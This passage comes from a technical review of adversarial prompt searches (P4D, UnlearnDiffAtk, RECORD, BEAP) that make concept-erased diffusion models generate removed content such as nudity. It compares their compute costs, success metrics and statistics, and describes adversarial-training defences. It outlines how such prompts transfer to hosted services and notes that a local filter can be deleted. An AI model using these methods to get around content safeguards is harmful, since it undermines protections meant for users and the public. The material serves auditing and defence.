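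Snapping may also have protected P4D's hard prompts from a bad step size. PEZ needs fairly large steps, or its vectors would take too long to reach a new token, and overshooting does little harm because the model only receives embeddings of real tokens. With free vectors, the same steps can move the prompt far from the text encoder's training inputs, and guidance then amplifies the resulting odd predictions. Repeating the soft search with a smaller learning rate, and then with more target images, would show which of these explanations is right, if either is. A failed soft search needs this kind of tuning before an auditor can treat it as a sign of robustness.

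Soft searches can fail even when hard ones partly succeed. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Textual Inversion recovered less than UnlearnDiffAtk did from the model erased with gradient ascent. The rule that soft prompts include all hard prompts doesn't apply to this comparison, because Textual Inversion learns one new "word" while UnlearnDiffAtk adds several tokens to a full prompt. A report on a soft search should give the number of free vectors, the text around them, and where they enter the model. Vectors placed after the text encoder go straight to the denoiser, so the test is more permissive than one where they must pass through the encoder.

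Finding free vectors that produce an erased concept is weaker evidence that the model retained it than finding words that do, because thousands of adjustable numbers can carry information about the target images into the model. This doubt applies to the result for churches on ScissorHands, which no word search confirmed. An auditor could check that result by running the same search for an object that the original model never learned to generate, a control similar to the digit test by Pham and colleagues.

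## Access and computing cost

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD compute gradients through the erased model, so a tester needs the model's weights to run any of them. They differ in what else they require and in how much computation each prompt takes.

### What each search needs

For comparison, two searches use no gradients. Ring-A-Bell (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) works only with the text encoder. It averages the difference between the vectors of prompts with and without the concept, then uses a genetic algorithm to find tokens that carry this difference. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEAP (black-box embedding-aware prompting), which only sends prompts to the erased model and receives images.

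| Search | Erased model | Original model | Text encoder | Target images | Other models used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Weights | Weights | Erased model's | One per prompt, from the original model | An image encoder, to compare trial images with the target |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights | Not needed | Erased model's | One per prompt, from any source | None |
| RECORD | Weights | Weights, by default | Erased model's | A set of images | None |
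| Ring-A-Bell | Not needed | Not needed | Erased model's | None | None |
| BEAP | Queries only | Not needed | Any public CLIP encoder | None | A language model, a concept detector and two image scorers |

After any of these searches, the tester also needs a classifier or a person to score the final images.

Zhang and colleagues say that the main advantage of UnlearnDiffAtk over P4D is that it does not need the original model, but they obtained all their reported success rates using target images from an unerased generator.

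An outside auditor could run P4D without the original model's weights if the developer supplied the model's predictions and the matching noisy latents. The predictions don't depend on the candidate prompt, so the developer could draw the noise in advance, compute all 3,000 predictions and store them in a file. For a standard Stable Diffusion 1.4 image, each prediction contains 16,384 numbers, and the whole set takes up about 100 MB at 16-bit precision. The same file would work for several prompt lengths and for both variants of P4D.

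The text encoder is rarely an obstacle, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a public one and most erasure methods don't change it. AdvUnlearn is an exception because it edits only the text encoder, so a tester has to pass candidate prompts through the edited version. Someone who only wanted the erased images could restore the original model by putting the public encoder back.

### The work behind one prompt

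Running times depend on the hardware, so this section counts the denoiser passes in each search. A gradient computation counts as two passes, one forward and one backward, because with frozen weights the backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass.

Each of P4D's 3,000 updates takes a forward and a backward pass through the erased model and a forward pass through the original, for a total of 9,000 passes. Chin and colleagues used 25 denoising steps for each of the 60 trial images, and guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, so the images add another 3,000 passes. RECORD visits each of its 64 token positions 20 times, and on each visit it computes 64 gradients and tests 64 tokens.

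| Search | Main work for one prompt | Approximate passes |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2,000 gradients | 4,000 |
| P4D | 3,000 gradients, 3,000 predictions by the original model, 60 trial images | 12,000 |
| RECORD, 16 tokens | 20,480 gradients, 20,480 token tests | 61,000 |
| RECORD, 64 tokens | 81,920 gradients, 81,920 token tests | 246,000 |

The RECORD figures leave out its checks against a fixed set of reference images, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

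Given these counts, RECORD's large lead over the other two searches may be partly due to extra computing. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* gave all three searches 64 tokens to make the comparison fair, but searches with the same prompt length can use different amounts of computing. If P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk ran for their usual number of updates, RECORD used about 20 times as many passes as P4D and 60 times as many as UnlearnDiffAtk. A fairer test would run P4D from 20 random starts and keep the best prompt.

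The same paper also reports results for RECORD with shorter prompts. A shorter prompt has fewer positions to search, but each pass takes the same compute for 16 tokens as for 64 because Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every prompt to the same length. The figures below are percentages of images from ESD models.

| Erased concept | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 26.2 | 40.0 | 64.0 |
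| Church | 58.0 | 67.0 | 75.2 |
| Garbage truck | 26.2 | 33.8 | 38.8 |
| Parachute | 31.0 | 36.6 | 44.6 |

With 16 tokens, RECORD still did better on all four concepts than P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk did with 64. It used about five times as many passes as P4D, so extra computing may explain some of the lead, but probably not all of it. A 16-token run is a reasonable start for an auditor because it takes a quarter of the computing of the full search. If churches already appear in 58% of images, the longer search will hardly change the verdict.

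GPU memory also limits these attacks. P4D keeps two generators loaded, and Chin and colleagues used two GPUs with 24 GB each. RECORD ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU with much more memory, but memory still limited it to one target image at a time. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* lists this memory use and the need for white-box access as RECORD's main weaknesses.

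### Measured running times

Zhang and colleagues timed their search and P4D's loss on a single RTX A6000 GPU. The figures are average minutes per prompt.

| Test | P4D's loss | UnlearnDiffAtk | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P prompts | 34.70 | 26.29 | 24.2% |
| Van Gogh's style | 50.79 | 38.87 | 23.5% |
| Objects | 43.65 | 31.32 | 28.2% |

(Their text gives the saving on I2P prompts as about 23.5%, which is the figure for Van Gogh's style.)

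They attribute the difference to the extra diffusion process that P4D needs to produce an unwanted image. But generating one target image takes only seconds, so most of the extra time probably comes from running the original model at every update. P4D would then need three passes per update instead of two, and avoiding the third would save up to a third of the time. The measured savings are a little smaller, as expected if both searches also spend time on other work.

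The style search took much longer than the I2P search even though it optimized three tokens instead of five, and the reason is less clear. Perhaps the search stops as soon as it finds a working prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk's average success rate was 82% on the I2P tests, 71% on objects and 65% on Van Gogh's style (top-1), and running times rise as the success rate falls. Three averages are weak evidence, but if the guess is right, a robust model takes longer to audit than a weak one, and a budget based on published averages will be too small for it.

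Chin and colleagues report that P4D takes 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two RTX A5000 GPUs, which is 40 to 60 GPU-minutes if both stay reserved throughout. These times aren't directly comparable with the 34.70 minutes above, because the hardware differs and Zhang and colleagues timed P4D's loss inside their own short-prefix search.

Advprompt, an older gradient-free search run for comparison, took 3 to 5 hours per prompt for 5,000 steps. Each step took 2 to 4 seconds, about as long as such a GPU needs to generate one image. A gradient indicates how to change every adjustable token after a single noise prediction, whereas a gradient-free search has to generate a whole image to test one candidate.

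P4D-N was also usually much more successful. On ESD, it found a working nudity prompt in nine of ten attempts, while Advprompt did so in one. For cars the counts were ten and five, and for French horns four and three. Chin and colleagues write that P4D did better in every category, but on the negative-prompt model Advprompt succeeded four times and P4D-N three times. Each test had only ten attempts, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

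BEAP has since weakened the case against searching without gradients. It generated an average of 32.1 images per starting prompt, including failed searches, and never more than 100. At 25 denoising steps per image, the average search takes about 1,600 passes, fewer than half as many as UnlearnDiffAtk. BEAP also runs a large language model and three scoring models, but its running time is closer to minutes than hours.

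### The cost of a full audit

An audit repeats the search for every test prompt. With UnlearnDiffAtk, the 142 nudity prompts take 142 × 26.29 minutes, or about 62 GPU-hours. The other rows use the same calculation with published times, and each covers one search on one erased model.

| Audit | Prompts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk, one object | 50 | 26 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 32 |
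| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | 142 | 62 |
| P4D's loss with the same short prefix, nudity | 142 | 82 |
| P4D-N, the nudity prompts that ESD had blocked | 361 | 241–361 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, all three I2P categories | 1,625 | 712 |

The full search takes 62 GPU-hours, far less than the 150,000 used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images but far more than the edit itself, which often takes minutes. A developer who tries twenty settings of an erasure method can't run the full search on each, and will probably have to choose a few candidates first using tests that need less computing.

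The searches for different prompts are independent, so eight GPUs would finish all 142 prompts in about eight hours. The tester could also run a random sample of 50 prompts, which would take 22 GPU-hours. For a success rate near 50%, the smaller sample would raise the standard error from about four percentage points to seven. That is precise enough to distinguish a 20% rate from a 70% rate, but not to rank two similar models.

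Running both losses on the 142 prompts takes about 144 GPU-hours, and trying three prompt lengths with each loss would triple that. Repeating the unchanged prompts with new seeds takes only a few seconds per image, so there is little reason to leave out that control.

### The dispute over realism

Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that earlier attacks assume an unrealistic attacker. Outsiders who use a hosted image generator don't have its weights, and many of the prompts these attacks produce are gibberish that a simple filter could catch.

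Chin and colleagues had already answered both objections. They concede that needing both models is somewhat restrictive, but P4D is a debugging tool for developers, who normally have full access to their own models. They also argue that a model shouldn't produce forbidden images for any prompt, even gibberish that a person is unlikely to type. They admit that some of P4D's prompts contain sensitive words related to the concept, so a list of banned words would stop a few of them.

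The evidence that gibberish is easy to filter is weaker than the objection suggests. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested a public gibberish detector that flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 26% of BEAP's, but a service using it as a filter would also reject 51% of the original, unaltered I2P prompts. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, separated the sets better, averaging 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell, 569 for BEAP and 505 for the original prompts. The researchers report neither measure for UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds only a few odd tokens to an existing prompt and might be harder to detect.

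A prompt filter protects only a hosted service. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that people who run an open model themselves can delete the filter from the code.

BEAP's setting is only partly realistic. Komaei Koma and colleagues switched off the safety filters, and their attacker may send up to 100 prompts and see every resulting image. They exclude services that delay feedback, withhold images or allow far fewer queries. A real service might block some images or suspend the account after several suspicious requests.

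### What a search without weights can find

BEAP starts from a prompt for the erased concept, such as a golf ball. A language model writes ten new prompts that describe the concept without naming it, and the erased model generates an image from each. Three scoring models rate whether the concept is present, how well the image matches the starting prompt, and how good it looks. BEAP picks three of the prompts, favoring those with better matches, and returns them with their scores to the language model, which writes the next ten. The search runs for at most ten rounds. To guide the wording, BEAP also gives the language model 20 common English words that a public CLIP encoder places close to the concept.

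Receler edits a model by adding a small trained component to its cross-attention layers. On a model edited this way, none of the 50 original golf-ball prompts produced a golf ball, but BEAP recovered one for 92% of them. The test on UCE is less informative because that model produced golf balls for 88% of the prompts without any attack.

Komaei Koma and colleagues compared BEAP with UnlearnDiffAtk on 200 nudity prompts from I2P. The scores are percentages of prompts, judged by a classifier that BEAP did not use to guide its search. The original model scored 50% on the unchanged prompts.

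| Erased model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 60 | 99 |
| ESD | 46 | 61 | 95 |
| MACE | 12 | 22 | 97 |
| SPM | 46 | 68 | 99 |
| Receler | 26 | 70 | 99 |

BEAP averaged 97.8% and UnlearnDiffAtk 56.2%, although BEAP had much less access. Part of this lead probably comes from the number of attempts, since BEAP could try up to 100 prompts for each starting prompt, while UnlearnDiffAtk normally ends with one. Even without an attack, ESD and SPM scored almost as high as the original model, so many attempts alone might have raised their rates a good deal. A control with the same number of paraphrases, written without feedback, would show how much the search contributed.

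UnlearnDiffAtk raised MACE's rate by only ten percentage points, and an auditor who relied on that result would have considered the model fairly robust. White-box access makes stronger searches possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular search will find the worst case. UnlearnDiffAtk changes a few tokens and follows a loss that only approximates success, whereas BEAP rewrites the whole prompt and scores finished images. An auditor who has the weights can also send prompts to the model, and so can run both attacks.

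BEAP's average success rate fell sharply, to 53.2%, under a stricter rule that also required a good match with the starting prompt and good image quality. UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 18.8% under the same rule, which favors BEAP because BEAP uses scores for prompt match and image quality to guide its search. If each failed search is counted as using the full 100 images, the published averages imply that BEAP needed about 87 images per starting prompt under this rule.

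### Open weights and closed services

If the erased weights are public, an attacker has easier options than a prompt search. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also public, so someone who wants images of the erased concept can use it instead. Without the original, the attacker could fine-tune the erased model. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* reports that this can reverse existing fine-tuning-based erasure even if the attacker doesn't know what was erased.

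White-box prompt search is a poor model of how most people would misuse an open generator. Developers can use it to test the erasure before release, as can outside auditors who have the weights. If the search finds a working prompt, the erasure is incomplete, even if no outsider would have found that prompt. A successful search is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see the concept. Natural prompts or a query-only search such as BEAP are better tests of that.

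Prompts found by a white-box search on one model sometimes work on another, so people can use them without access to the second model's weights. In early 2024, Chin and colleagues took P4D-K prompts for nudity that had succeeded against all four of their protected models and tried them on three other systems. The prompts succeeded 8.77% of the time on DALL·E 3, 30.70% on Midjourney and 56.14% on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. These percentages match 10, 35 and 64 successes out of 114 prompts. Chin and colleagues call all three systems closed-source, although SDXL's weights are public.

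DALL·E 3 refused some of the prompts and left the nudity out of most of the images it produced. The trial did not test the prompts in their original wording, so it can't separate the effect of P4D's added tokens from that of the text around them.

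## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Papers use different rules to turn the images generated from an attack's prompts into a success rate, and their results also vary. For UnlearnDiffAtk on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased nudity, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 76.05%, while *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports 19.2%. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of attacks that retrain the erased model, reports 3.51% under its stricter count.

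### Which prompts enter the test

Chin and colleagues excluded prompts that already got past the erased model, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept them. Zhang and colleagues write that they first confirmed that the erased models could not generate the unwanted images, yet 29 of the 142 nudity prompts worked on ESD without any attack. Their 76% success rate includes those 29 prompts. The attack added 79 more, which is 56% of all 142 prompts and 70% of the 113 that ESD had blocked.

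The denominator can even change within one table. When Zhang and colleagues tried their ESD prompts on other models, the rates for unedited Stable Diffusion fit a total of 113 prompts (90.27% is 102 of 113), but those for newer versions edited with Forget-Me-Not fit 142. They don't mention a change of test set, so a reader could easily compare the columns as if they covered the same prompts.

Interpreting a success rate also requires the original model's rate on the same prompts. Tae and colleagues used 95 I2P prompts, and the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no erasure, produced explicit nudity in 52.28% of the images. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a reference rate for everyday objects and animals. Its detector found the requested object or animal in 96.1% of the original model's images and 26.5% of ESD's.

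An optimized input can produce a concept more reliably than a plain request does, so an attacked model's rate can exceed the original model's. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the classifier found nudity in 87.6% of the original model's images, but in 98.4% of the images ESD generated from optimized embeddings.

### Images per prompt

Converting a success rate per image into a rate per prompt requires knowing how the hits are spread over the prompts. Suppose each of ten prompts produces a garbage truck in 30% of its images, and one hit is enough for a prompt to count as a success. The rate per image is 30%, but about 66% of the prompts succeed with three images each, and about 97% with ten. If instead three of the prompts always work and the other seven never do, the rate per image and both rates per prompt are 30%.

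Chin and colleagues generate three images per prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one image is a hit. Tae and colleagues also generate three images per prompt, but count each image separately. The software toolkit for testing erasure methods described in eval-learn's *ASR P4D* also counts images, so its "P4D attack success rate" measures something different from the failure rate in the P4D paper.

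### What the classifier counts

NudeNet looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The tester decides how high the score must be and which body parts count. Chin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45, and Tae and colleagues set it at 0.6. Zhang and colleagues name the detector but don't give a threshold.

Tae and colleagues counted the same images in two ways. Their permissive count includes any image that triggers any of NudeNet's nine exposed-body classes, which include armpits, bellies, male chests and feet. Their strict count uses only the five classes for explicit nudity. In one test, 44 of 285 images met the permissive standard but not the strict one. Of the 27 that triggered only one extra class, 21 triggered the armpit class, so the permissive count might treat a picture of someone in a sleeveless shirt as a failed erasure. The strict count can instead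 overlook successful attacks, because NudeNet can miss nudity that is small, partly hidden or facing away.

For violence and other disturbing content, these studies use Q16, which compares an image's CLIP vector with two learned vectors, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate content, and assigns the label of the closer one. Chin and colleagues note that it tends to flag harmless images. Tae and colleagues accept the label Q16 assigns, whereas the eval-learn toolkit requires a score of 0.9. The toolkit also uses Q16 by default for every concept except nudity. A tester who erased garbage trucks with this default would check the images for inappropriate content rather than for garbage trucks, and would probably conclude that the erasure had worked.

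Object classifiers usually do well on ordinary photos. The French horn classifier that Chin and colleagues used made no errors on its validation set, which covers ten easily distinguished classes. Their car detector, with a confidence threshold of 0.7, was right 79.78% of the time on a public photo collection. We can't infer much from either figure about accuracy on the odd images that an erased model may generate from a string of random tokens.

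For painting styles, Zhang and colleagues report both top-1 and top-3 rates. Tae and colleagues dropped the top-1 rate because the unedited Flux model scored 0% on it for both Van Gogh and Picasso, so the rate couldn't measure what an edit removed.

*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a diffusion classifier for every concept. The classifier chooses among 50 painters, 50 objects, or four labels for the nudity test, plus an empty label in each case, and averages each label's denoising error over ten noise samples. The result therefore depends on which labels are listed. A painting vaguely like Van Gogh's might count as a success if the other 49 painters are all from the Renaissance, but as a failure if Gauguin is among them.

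### False alarms

Chin and colleagues had human reviewers check every image that a classifier had flagged. For nudity on ESD, the reviewers rejected 6.70% of the flagged images from P4D-N, compared with 31% of those from random tokens. For French horns, they rejected 11.18% of those from P4D-N and 96.15% of those from random tokens. Chin and colleagues call these percentages false positive rates, but that term usually means the share of clean images that a classifier flags by mistake.

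The difference matters because the share of false alarms among flagged images depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of images that contain a garbage truck and 1% of those that don't. If 5,000 of 10,000 images contain a truck, it flags 4,750 correctly and 50 by mistake, so about 1% of the flagged images are false alarms. If only 100 contain a truck, it flags 95 correctly and 99 by mistake, so more than half are false alarms. Random prompts rarely produce the concept, so we would expect a larger share of their flagged images to be false alarms even if the classifier worked equally well on both sets. Chin and colleagues suggest another reason, that random prompts produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, and both may apply.

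A tester can correct for these errors. If $p$ is the true share of images with the concept, $s$ is the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of other images that it flags by mistake, then the expected measured rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Estimating $s$ requires people to look at unflagged images too. Chin and colleagues checked only the flagged ones, so they could not find nudity or horns that the classifier missed.

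Their own correction is rougher. They appear to have reduced P4D-N's original 54.29% on ESD by 6.70% of its value, the share of *images* that people rejected, to get 50.65%. A recount would have given a whole number of successful prompts, but 50.65% of 361 is 182.8. A recount would remove a prompt only if all its hits were false alarms, so the corrected rate could be higher or lower than 50.65%.

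The same arithmetic shows that false alarms can greatly inflate a control's success rate. For French horns, the corrected 0.50% for random tokens implies an uncorrected rate of 13%, or 26 of 200 test cases. The correction lowered P4D-N's rate by less, from 70.5% to 62.62%, so the gap between the search and its control grew from 57.5 percentage points to about 62.

### The nudity test on ESD in whole prompts

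Zhang and colleagues compared both attacks with a baseline of adding random text to the prompt. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the 29 prompts that worked at first continued to work.

| Test on ESD | Rate (%) | Working prompts, of 142 | Recovered prompts, of the 113 blocked at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.42 | 29 | 0 |
| Random added text | 57.75 | 82 | 53 |
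| P4D's loss | 69.71 | 99 | 70 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05 | 108 | 79 |

The gradient search added 26 prompts to the 53 that random text recovered, about a third of the attack's apparent gain over the unchanged wording. The 53 are still evidence against the erasure, since a user could type random text too, but they don't show that the search is good.

Random text was tried 40 times per prompt, matching the number of iterations in the attacks. A prompt probably counted as a success if any of its 40 tries succeeded, because 57.75% corresponds to a whole number of prompts, which an average over all 5,680 images would rarely do. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they tested an image at every iteration or only at the end, so it is unclear whether the attacks also got 40 chances.

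Chin and colleagues gave their attack more chances to succeed than their random controls. P4D could choose among 60 trial prompts, while each control used a single random prompt. A stricter control would generate 60 random prompts, choose one by the same image comparison, and then run the usual three-image test.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the wording and changed only the random seed. The 14.01% success rate they report is the average share of successful images over 40 seeds, not the share of prompts that worked at least once. About 796 of the 5,680 images were successful, and those could have come from as few as 20 prompts or from all 142. The rate therefore doesn't show that new seeds are ineffective, and it can't be compared with the 82 prompts that random text recovered. A tester can find out how many prompts worked at least once by generating the images again, which would take about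 five hours on one GPU at three seconds per image.

### How much of a difference could be chance

If the 142 prompts are a random sample of similar prompts, the standard error of UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7605 \times 0.2395}{142}} \approx 0.036$$

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 7 percentage points, so the test is compatible with a true rate from 69% to 83%. This margin accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. Rerunning the search from another random start or repeating the erasure could add more.

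UnlearnDiffAtk beat P4D's loss by nine prompts, or 6.3 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of 5.3 points for the difference, so the gap is about 1.2 standard errors and would often arise by chance. By the same calculation, UnlearnDiffAtk's lead over random text is 3.3 standard errors, so the evidence that the search works better than random text is much stronger than the evidence that UnlearnDiffAtk's loss works better than P4D's.

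However, the samples weren't independent, because both attacks used the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for any attack and others are hard, and a paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at prompts where the attacks disagree. If $b$ prompts worked only with UnlearnDiffAtk and $c$ only with P4D, the gap in standard errors is

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The published totals give $b-c=9$ but not $b+c$, where $b$ is the number of prompts on which only UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded and $c$ is the number on which only P4D did. If UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded wherever P4D did, then $b=9$ and $c=0$, and the gap is 3 standard errors. Two equally good attacks would split nine disagreements this unevenly about 0.4% of the time. At the other extreme, at least one attack succeeded on every prompt, so $b=43$ and $c=34$, and the gap is 1.0 standard errors. Without results for each prompt, we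 can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Tests that score several images per prompt need another adjustment. With $N$ images in total, $m$ images per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between images from the same prompt, the test is about as informative as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. For the 500 images behind the 19.2% figure, with ten per prompt, a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 91. The standard error would then be 4.1 points instead of 1.8. Resampling whole prompts, rather than single images, gives a suitable margin without having to estimate $\rho$.

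A measured success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If a search fails on all 50 test prompts, its true success rate could still be about 6%.

Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't necessarily make the test harder. In one of its tests, *TINA* (2026) uses 1,000 existing attack prompts with one image each and a fixed seed, which keeps the margin of error to about 3 percentage points. But those prompts were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so resisting them is easier for an erased model than resisting a new search.

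### Why the published figures differ

All three papers call their measure an attack success rate, but they have little else in common.

| | Zhang and colleagues | *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | Tae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD (%) | 76.05 | 19.2 | 3.51 strict, 16.84 permissive |
| No attack on ESD (%) | 20.42 | 49.2 | 0.70 strict, 9.12 permissive |
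| Original model (%) | Not given | 87.6 | 52.28 strict, 69.47 permissive |
| What counts as one result | A prompt | An image | An image |
| Size of test | 142 prompts | 50 prompts, 10 images each | 95 prompts, 3 images each |
| Classifier | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | NudeNet, threshold 0.6 |
| Tokens in the search | 5, before the original prompt | 64 | Official code, length not given |

The 19.2% is far below the 49.2% for no attack, so the optimized prompts worked less well than a plain request. ESD's robustness can't explain this, since RECORD reached 70.6% on the same model. The classifier can't explain it either, because it scored all of these images and found nudity in most of the original model's. The remaining difference is in the search. UnlearnDiffAtk optimized 64 tokens, and the original request was only the starting point for the first few, which the search could then replace.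 My best guess is that the request was lost during optimization, but no published test isolates this.

Counting all nine classes of body parts raises the 3.51% to 16.84%, or 48 of the same images. If success were counted by prompt instead of by image, and one hit were enough, at most 48 of the 95 prompts could have succeeded, or 50.5%. Even with both rules at their most generous, the result is more than 25 points below 76.05%.

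Part of the rest probably comes from the erased models and the prompts. Tae and colleagues' copy of ESD produced less detected nudity before the attack, even under the permissive count. The edit may have been stronger, the prompts milder or the detection threshold higher, and the published figures don't separate these explanations.

The attack itself may also have worked poorly in Tae and colleagues' test. Under the strict count, UnlearnDiffAtk did worse than no attack on four of the six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Concept Ablation, the rate fell from 10.53% without the attack to zero with it. UnlearnDiffAtk also did poorly on Van Gogh's style, reaching only 8% on ESD, compared with 76% in the original test. The classifier can't explain that gap, because Tae and colleagues used the one Zhang and colleagues had released, with the same top-3 rule and the same number of prompts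 (50).

The nudity figures are also odd. All twelve of UnlearnDiffAtk's rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, strict and permissive, correspond to counts within half an image of a multiple of one thirtieth of the 285 images. Only about one in six possible counts is that close. Testing 30 different images and then repeating them or scaling up the counts would produce this pattern. Tae and colleagues describe no such step, so this explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic. If it is right, the 3.51% may come from a single successful image.

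Default settings can also produce low success rates. The eval-learn toolkit runs P4D for 10 updates by default, whereas Chin and colleagues used 3,000. According to the toolkit's documentation, 10 updates are enough only to check that the software runs. If the tester doesn't supply the erased model's weights, the search runs against the unedited model instead. Results from such runs might still appear in a table as "P4D".

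### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell a robust model from a weak search or a strict classifier. For each success rate, a report should state:

- the number of successes and the number of prompts, how the tester chose the prompts, and whether prompts that worked without an attack are included;
- the results on the same prompts for the original model, for the erased model without an attack, and for random text and new seeds with as many tries as the attack had;
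- the number of images per prompt, whether one hit was enough, and how many trial images the search could inspect before choosing its final prompt;
- the classifier and its version, the classes and threshold, and the results of a human check that covered both flagged and unflagged images;
- the exact copy of the erased model, and the search's starting text, number of tokens, their position and the number of updates;
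- a margin of error that treats images from the same prompt as related.

The most useful addition is a file with one row for each image, listing the prompt's number, the seed, the attack and the classifier's scores for every class. Readers can then apply a different threshold, count by prompt instead of by image, or run the paired test that isn't possible with Zhang and colleagues' totals. For sensitive concepts, the file can identify prompts by number alone, so publishing it doesn't require publishing a list of working attacks.

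## Testing models trained to resist these attacks

Developers can search for attack prompts themselves and train the model to resist what they find. Several groups have built erasure methods that do this, and the published attack success rates against these methods are often below 20% and sometimes zero under P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. These rates are harder to interpret than ESD's because developers often train the model against a search much like the one used in the test.

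### How AdvUnlearn trains against an attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduce AdvUnlearn. Several of them had also worked on UnlearnDiffAtk. Their method alternates between attacking the model and updating it. In each of 1,000 rounds, it places a random vector before the concept's prompt $c_e$ and adjusts that vector for 30 gradient steps, using P4D's loss:

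$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_e, t) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

It then makes one update to the erased model, with the attack prompt $c^*$ held fixed:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}(\theta', c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, \tilde c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, \tilde c, t) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

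Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}$ is ESD's training loss with the attack prompt in place of the concept's name. The other term penalizes any change in the model's predictions for harmless prompts $\tilde c$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The harmless prompts come from a list of 243, all of the form "a photo of [object]".

Zhang and colleagues developed this design in stages. The table gives their results for nudity, with success rates in percent under UnlearnDiffAtk. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares generated images with real photos, using features computed by an image-recognition network, and a lower value means better images.

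| Method | Part of the model edited | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with attack training | Denoiser | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Training ESD against attacks without the penalty on harmless prompts made it more robust but noticeably damaged its images. Adding the penalty restored most of the image quality but lost most of the robustness. Only editing the text encoder instead of the denoiser achieved both a low attack success rate and a reasonable FID. This change may have helped so much because a typed prompt can reach the denoiser only through the encoder.

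The balance still depends on $\gamma$ and the choice of harmless prompts. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, from 0.282 to 0.300 (the original model scores 0.311), but it also raised the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove any of the harmless prompts that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the success rate was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, presumably because the penalty preserved some of what the rest of the training was meant to erase.

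The reported loss of image quality is smaller for other concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 2% of prompts for Van Gogh's style, with an FID of 16.96, and on 6% for churches, with an FID of 18.06. These tests used the attack's usual settings.

Training for 1,000 rounds takes about 22 hours on an RTX A6000, at 78.57 seconds per round. A version with a single attack step per round takes about 3.4 hours, but attacks for nudity succeed against the resulting model 28.87% of the time.

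### RACE and later defences

RACE, another method from 2024, uses a simpler attack during training. It shifts the vectors of the concept's own prompt by a small amount $\delta$, no entry of which may exceed a limit $\rho$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \rho}\; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e + \delta, t) \rVert_2^2$$

This is the true-noise loss, so the attack needs no predictions from the original model, and each step takes less compute than AdvUnlearn's. The resulting model is less robust than AdvUnlearn's. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists a 47% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against RACE on nudity, compared with 80% against ESD.

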